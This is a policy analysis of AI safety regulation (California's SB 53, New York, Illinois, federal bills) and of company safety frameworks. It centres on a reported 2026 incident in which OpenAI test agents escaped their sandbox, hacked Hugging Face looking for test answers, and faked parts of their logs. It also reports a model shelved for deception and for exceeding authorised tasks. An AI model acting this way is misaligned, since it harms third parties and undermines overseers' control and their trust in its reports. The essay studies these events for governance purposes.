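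Newsom was right that size is a poor guide to danger, but this is a weak reason for a veto because it does not justify leaving large models unregulated. If a threshold misses some dangerous models, a legislature can add another way to cover them, as the EU did when it let the Commission designate models below 10^25 FLOP. His complaint about basic functions is stronger, because it concerns burdens that do not improve safety.

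### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the California report on frontier AI, and he signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. Wiener had kept the 10^26 threshold that Newsom had criticised, but attached much lighter duties to it. That trade is defensible, because a crude threshold does less damage when the duties it triggers are light. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

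| Subject | Every frontier developer | Added for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | None | A published framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, reviewed every year |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| Internal use of models | None | Summaries of risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
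| Critical safety incidents | Report to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| Statements about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading | The same for statements about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | An anonymous internal channel |
| Fines | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

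The last row shows that the lower tier is weaker than it looks. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report an incident, but the state cannot fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so.

Most of these duties refer to "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

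The phrase "single incident" excludes harm that builds up across many separate events. A thousand separate break-ins costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition. A flawed hiring model shared by thousands of employers would not meet it either. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk at least mentions harm that spreads along the value chain, while California's lawmakers had in mind something closer to a sudden, one-time disaster.

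The law leaves the content of the safety plans to the companies. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, defends this arrangement. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and keeps the means to check it. On this view, SB 53 mainly serves to collect evidence for later laws and should be judged by whether that evidence reaches the state.

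Late changes to the bill made that less likely. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed amendments that limited some categories of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced public disclosure of assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

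### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could attack computer systems. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards for the test and was running the models in an isolated environment without internet access. Without being told to, agents built on the models (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) got out of that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the test's answers or for how OpenAI was scoring it.

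The agents took about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without naming a culprit. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

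Other companies then checked their records. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations, after an outside evaluator left an internet connection open by mistake. Meta also disclosed an incident.

The incident was a nearly ideal test of a reporting law. Models more capable than any the public had seen, running with fewer safeguards than the public versions, had harmed a company that had no part in the experiment. The damage was also modest. OpenAI told legislators it had found no evidence that the agents had reached its own customers' data or gained broad access to the data of Hugging Face's customers.

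### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

Two Assembly committees held a hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the companies' accounts came from "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. Snow answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

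He did not specify which threshold he meant. He was referring to remarks by Bauer-Kahan, who had made two complaints. She said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether any company was complying now. She also said that the law's bar for harm, 50 people or $1 billion, left "gaping holes". After Snow's answer, she listed the tests again, with compute and spending alongside injury and damage. The spending test presumably referred to revenue, which determines the tier and the fines but does not affect the duty to report.

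The state's later statements suggest that the law's definition of an incident excluded this one. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the legislature had not meant companies to report every cybersecurity incident they are involved in. That explanation would be odd if the office thought the models were too small for the law to apply. Snow also told the committees that, since the break-ins, the state had briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations.

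The definition has four categories. Three require that somebody has already suffered harm:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.

The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could only fall into the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each condition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought it debatable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had merely used every available means to finish the task. The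 testing condition was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the exercise to measure attacks on set targets in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The catastrophic risk condition looked hardest to satisfy, because the incident was so far from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The remaining condition concerns risk, and the state's reading of it is open to challenge. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without human oversight and escape from a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and the agents did both. It seems strained to hold that this showed no material increase in the risk of a larger incident of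 the same kind. But a company deciding whether to report can reasonably conclude that it didn't, and a reporting duty that depends on such an argument will produce few reports.

The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle. SB 53 requires reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's two models were. Bauer-Kahan probably went too far in claiming that no company had met the thresholds in 2025, since Kumar and Manning estimated that two models had already passed 10^26 that April. Still, a leading model can fall below the compute threshold, and Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models did. One of the models in Anthropic's own incidents was not a frontier model, and at the hearing the company's witness, Kyla Guru, asked whether legislators should lower the threshold now that less capable models were also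 doing dangerous things.

On the evidence so far, the state relied on the definition of an incident, and nobody has shown publicly that the compute threshold also excluded this break-in. The definition and the threshold need separate fixes. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made the break-in reportable on the state's reading, and a wider definition would still miss a future one if the model involved fell below the threshold.

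Wiener believes that SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the incident. It defined an incident more broadly than SB 53 does. A model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested would have counted if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, without requiring that anyone had been hurt. The bill would also have required annual audits, although no auditor can be sure of spotting such a problem in advance. But SB 1047 had the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, and a cost test too, so if OpenAI's models were too small for SB 53, they would also have been too small for SB 1047.

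### What a report would have contained

Even if SB 53 had required a report, the state would have learned little from it, because a report must include little more than the date of the incident and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know to judge this incident: how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

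OpenAI did let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate, but only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Another drawback of voluntary disclosure is that a company that says nothing attracts less scrutiny than one that cooperates.

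Arnold and Llerena's remedy amounts to an argument from proportionality. Because a basic report takes so little effort, the state should require one for a wide range of events, including anything unexpected that reveals advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or a security failure. It could keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. They would also let companies report routine matters periodically and in aggregate, and send only a short notice while staff are still dealing with an emergency. SB 53 instead sets a very high threshold for reporting, although reporting is one of the law's least burdensome duties.

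The break-in was, however, reportable under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI did tell the European AI Office about it, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026). The Act's duty to report serious incidents can apply to a serious cybersecurity breach without 50 victims or a billion dollars in losses. Herbosch does not expect the Act to reach every future incident of this kind. California's law is clearer than the Act about models that a company never puts on the market, because its definitions cover a model from the moment its developer begins training.

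### The November 2026 review

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen SB 53, Constantin reported in August (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Newsom ordered a review and published it on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI alignment at Johns Hopkins; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who once advised the US AI Safety Institute.

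The review makes four main proposals, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises:

- **Baseline standards.** The state, instead of the companies, would set minimum standards that all AI companies must follow.
- **Independent checks.** Companies would undergo outside testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
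- **Incidents and shutdown.** More incidents would become reportable. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- **Self-improving AI.** The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

None of these headline proposals sets a new compute threshold. The first makes the threshold less important, since a standard for all AI companies does not need one to determine who must comply. The second revives the outside audits from SB 1047. The third revives that bill's shutdown requirement and addresses the gap that the break-in exposed. In effect, the governor's own agency has recommended much of what he vetoed, and more.

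All of this needs legislation, though some of the groundwork is already law. Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The state has until January 2028 to certify the verifiers, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The same article shows why independence needs rules. METR's investigation of the break-in used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied for free, and METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as one of the attackers.

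### Whether standards for everyone can be proportionate

A rule that covers all developers can still be proportionate if it requires less of small firms, although the usual way to spare them is to exempt them. Whether California's rule would do this depends on how the cost of each duty varies across developers.

Some duties place little burden on small firms even without a size threshold. A duty to report when a model breaks into somebody's systems requires almost nothing of a firm whose models never do. The same is true of a ban on lying about risks. Exempting small firms from such duties saves them very little, and the state loses reports it should want if Newsom's 2024 argument about small models is right. The proposed cap on self-improvement would in practice affect only a few companies, because automating AI research at scale takes enormous computing power.

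Independent testing is different because much of its cost is fixed. If a thorough assessment costs $400,000, the value of METR's credits, that is 0.08 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above SB 53's revenue line and 20 per cent for a start-up with $2 million in revenue. An ordinary assessment should cost less than an inquiry into a major break-in, but the ratio between the two percentages would stay the same. If California required such testing "through all stages" from every firm that trains or adapts a model, the requirement would not be proportionate in any useful sense.

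The state could avoid this by making the baseline a short screening. Every developer would check whether its model has dangerous abilities or comes close to a model that does, and only those with a worrying result would pay for outside testing. Proportionality would then depend on findings about the model instead of the developer's size. One drawback is that a firm cannot know the result of a screening in advance, whereas it can calculate its training compute before it starts. Another is that officials writing standards would decide the details, and their choices get less public attention than a number in a statute. They could also easily write a screening so loose that every firm passes, or so strict that it becomes a full assessment.

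The case against detailed standards is that they go out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and SB 53 was based on the same reasoning. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on developers making the disclosures, and SB 53 did not require any in its first serious test.

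### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, and Arnold and Llerena note that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. If the break-in fell outside SB 53, it would also fall outside the other two laws.

The laws differ in their provisions beyond the definition. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, three days before the agents' attack began, requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices. Dunne (2026) says no other American jurisdiction requires this, and sees the three laws as a coordinated set in which California provides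 transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. Because the largest developers operate in all three states, they must meet the strictest version of each duty. An Illinois audit could find weaknesses in how a company isolates its tests, whether or not any incident was reportable.

With shared definitions, companies don't have to track three different sets of covered models, but a drafting error spreads to every state that copies the text. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

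Three federal proposals would go further than the states have. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
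| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval required before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised bill also adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act fits the Hugging Face case best. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have noticed the irregularities in May, and third-party liability would have given Hugging Face a claim without anyone having to settle whether the agents had been deceptive. Schiff's requirement of approval before release would not have prevented the damage, because the model had not yet been released when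 it caused it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The break-in involved one released model and one prototype, under test conditions OpenAI had chosen, on computers OpenAI was responsible for securing. Much of what went wrong came from how the company worked. Supporters of entity-based regulation have this kind of case in mind when they propose to attach duties to the developer instead of to each model.

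Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the main argument for regulating companies rather than individual models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They suggest a trigger such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. They argue that compute thresholds become outdated because developers now gain more capability from later training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. They also argue that a law applied to one model at a time can miss many of the worst risks, which do not belong to any single released model. These include theft of research secrets, careless use of unreleased systems inside the company, and pressure on staff to cut corners.

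Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues take a similar view in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They argue that auditors should examine a company's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as its public products. An auditor with that scope could have asked the questions that METR and Redwood Research had to leave out.

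Bommasani's objection that small companies can make influential models is much weaker when the threshold is research spending rather than revenue, because spending rises first. SB 53's upper tier depends on revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. It could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and still be exempt from the framework, the quarterly summaries and the fines. A ballot measure proposed in California would have avoided this problem. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), it would have created a commission to regulate companies that do substantial AI research and development in the state and meet certain tests of scale.

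An entity-based trigger would have covered OpenAI and every model it ran, regardless of how much compute was used to train each one. But it would not have changed the definition of an incident, which would still have excused OpenAI from reporting.

The usual reply is that a small firm can build a dangerous model, an argument Newsom made in 2024 against a different threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3 would cost a little over $2 million. The research behind such a model costs far more than its final training run, but a firm that starts from somebody else's openly released model can skip most of that research. Guru described how attackers already break an attack into small steps, give the simpler ones to less capable models whose weights anyone can download, and use a frontier model only for the parts that need it.

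How much this reply weakens the case depends on the kind of danger. General abilities, such as skill at hacking, have tended to appear first at the companies that spend the most and to reach cheaper models some months later. If the state learns about these abilities from the large companies, it has time to warn hospitals and water utilities before small firms catch up. An entity-based trigger therefore covers the right developers at the right time for general abilities, provided the reporting works. It gives no such warning when a small firm reaches a dangerous ability first, with a specialised model that no large company has built.

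SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds. To reach both kinds of danger, a legislature would have to treat the tests as alternatives instead, so that the upper tier covered companies that spend heavily on research and also any model with a specified dangerous ability, whoever made it. A small firm covered because of its model's ability would need duties that address that ability, such as screening customers or securing the weights, but could skip most of the paperwork designed for a company the size of OpenAI.

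## Company policies that tie safeguards to tested abilities

The largest AI companies have already written their own rules that tie safeguards to specific dangerous abilities. To set a capability threshold, a developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a chemical weapon. It then tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, or if the tests cannot rule it out, the developer adds certain safeguards before going further.

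The part about ruling out abilities matters because tests seldom give a clear answer, and a rule that required proof would leave a model without stronger safeguards while experts were unsure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections because it could no longer show that the model was below the company's threshold for help with weapons, although it had not shown that the model had crossed it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release.

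Safeguards can also vary with the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. A compute threshold therefore could not distinguish between them. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

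### Three frameworks compared

The best known of these policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version came out in September 2025.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment (exploratory) |
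| Levels | Two for weapons, one for each other risk | High and Critical | One or more "critical capability levels" per risk |
| What a level requires | A company plan, plus stronger measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Security and deployment measures matched to the level |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

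Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework commits OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the family that worried OpenAI in August, was on sale by mid-November, so any halt cannot have lasted long.

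Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it guards Fable against them. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing and pointed out that the earlier version's Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He accepts that society has to provide much of the defence against persuasion, but does not think this excuses the developer. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be immediate or irreversible has much the same effect as the words "single incident"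 in California's SB 53, since it tends to exclude harm that builds up slowly.

Insiders make the decision at all three companies. Anthropic has the most elaborate check on them. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve as well. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.

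### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic worries about AI that speeds up AI research because every other danger on its list could then arrive sooner than anyone had prepared for. It considers its threshold for this ability met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration", probably because of automation.

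For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the faster of two rates, the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress.

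If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithmic progress to more than double. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so "effective" compute grows ninefold. Two such years in one would mean 81-fold growth. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

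Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for the researchers. Cotra works at METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. New algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments, and in a simple model where the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Labour must become nine times as productive to triple the rate of progress with the same compute. Cotra's range is four to nine, because algorithms might only need to improve twice as fast. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. The figure is very uncertain, but it explains why Anthropic insists that doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

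Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, replaced it in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be far slower without it. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but it means AI could be doing most of a company's research without meeting the threshold.

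The dramatic-acceleration route now measures how fast a company is improving its models rather than what one model can do, so it is closer to entity-based regulation than to a test of a model. It is also hard to check from outside, because the relevant evidence includes models the company has never released.

### What METR found

METR saw some of that evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to try the models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR takes no payment for such work, though *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

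The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

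METR also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Progress may have been slower on messier work whose results are hard to grade. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

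Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's newer, unreleased models make it much harder to believe that the company made a single jump, with the first Mythos model, and then carried on at the old pace. One could still argue this from the public models alone, so someone judging the trend from product launches would have missed the best evidence for it.

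METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. On the 1.9-fold estimate, AI would then have added about 0.7 to the old rate of 1. An 80 per cent share would meet the policy's requirement that automation account for a substantial part of the increase, but METR called the figure a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

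The assessment's main weakness is that readers can't check much of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second concern is a real safety reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the problem worse. It justifies withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from a government body that can keep it confidential. California, for example, could ask for it along with the confidential summaries that SB 53 already requires.

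An earlier disagreement shows why outside access matters. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same risk report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The public statement was therefore defensible but too reassuring.

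### What crossing the threshold changed

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it disclosed where it stood on the threshold in filings for investors. On 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted parts, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic already had. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day it stated in a further filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

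Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. It is significant that a securities filing was the first place to look, because a company can face legal claims for misleading investors, while a voluntary policy carries no such legal risk.

Relying on expectations is sensible, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already done. In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic does not identify the future models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

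At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and an internal team that is better at defeating its safeguards than all the outside testers it pays. It will report on all this, subject to review by at least one independent party.

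Its recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that no user, thief or malicious insider, including the chief executive, could use its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. That would probably require security at about the level the research institute RAND calls SL4, which is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard by itself.

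It is also unclear whether Anthropic's duty to obtain a full external review has begun. The duty applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed this threshold, but Anthropic made its November decision without finding that any existing model had crossed it. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

### The promise to pause

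Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with plans the company expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, and recommendations it hopes everyone will adopt.

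Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay whose author worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, defends the rewrite and argues for treating these policies as works in progress "rather than sacred cows".

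Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. This is unlikely soon because OpenAI is close behind in capability. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections fall short of theirs. This is also unlikely soon, because after the Hugging Face break-in Anthropic could hardly claim strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk. In the most likely situation, a close race with uneven safety, the policy allows Anthropic to pause but does not require it to.

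In November 2026, more than a thousand people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to the Center for AI Safety, which organised it. The statement accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and the organisers cited the February change. The timing partly supports them. Two weeks before that change, Anthropic (2026) had written on its policy page that confidently ruling out its old threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise when it was about to become harder to keep, and it conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while careless ones raced ahead, had not yet arisen.

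Still, the collective action argument is a good one. Anthropic, itself a developer, is in effect saying that developers alone cannot manage the risk. It naturally concludes that third parties should decide which companies must justify their safety and whether their arguments are good enough. The collective action argument is weaker as a defence of what replaced the promise, because a company could have kept a duty to pause, with an exception for a proven race, and let an outside party decide when the exception applied.

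OpenAI has similarly reserved the freedom to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading from 2025, praises the company for covering misaligned models used internally but complains that it never says how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Both companies address legal requirements in separate documents, and OpenAI published its own for California and the EU in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework also includes practices beyond what the law requires, which remain voluntary.

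Yet that September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI later said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

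This is the best evidence from 2026 that following internal standards can put a company at a disadvantage. But the problem was the model's behaviour, which a capability threshold might not have detected, since a model can become less trustworthy without becoming more capable. The July break-in and the European Commission's public warning about recalls had also given OpenAI reasons for caution. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, and outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it met the standard its predecessor missed.

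### What the tests can and cannot establish

Tests measure ability directly, and a developer can repeat them after fine-tuning or when a model gets new tools. But a test establishes only a lower bound on ability, because a model may fail a task when the testers have not tried hard enough to get it to succeed. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Results also depend on how long a model is allowed to compute before answering. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists in its table of contents the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

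Tests can also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on the company report of the same name, notes that models scored near the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research. These tests can no longer rule anything out, so the company has to rely on judgement and surveys. METR (2026) had already criticised this reliance in May, when it found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

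A correct test result is of little use if the safeguards then fail. The same commentary reports that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests about chemistry and biology. Nobody had noticed it for eleven months. The company had set the threshold, decided that its models needed safeguards and built them, but an outside inspector might have found the gap sooner.

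Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) describe a more ambitious approach in *Risk Tiers*, which came out of an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They would sort systems by expected harm, based on each harm's likelihood and severity, who might use the system and what defences exist. For example, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable. Where nobody can estimate such numbers, as with loss of control, developers would work through representative scenarios instead, and use capability thresholds only as a last resort.

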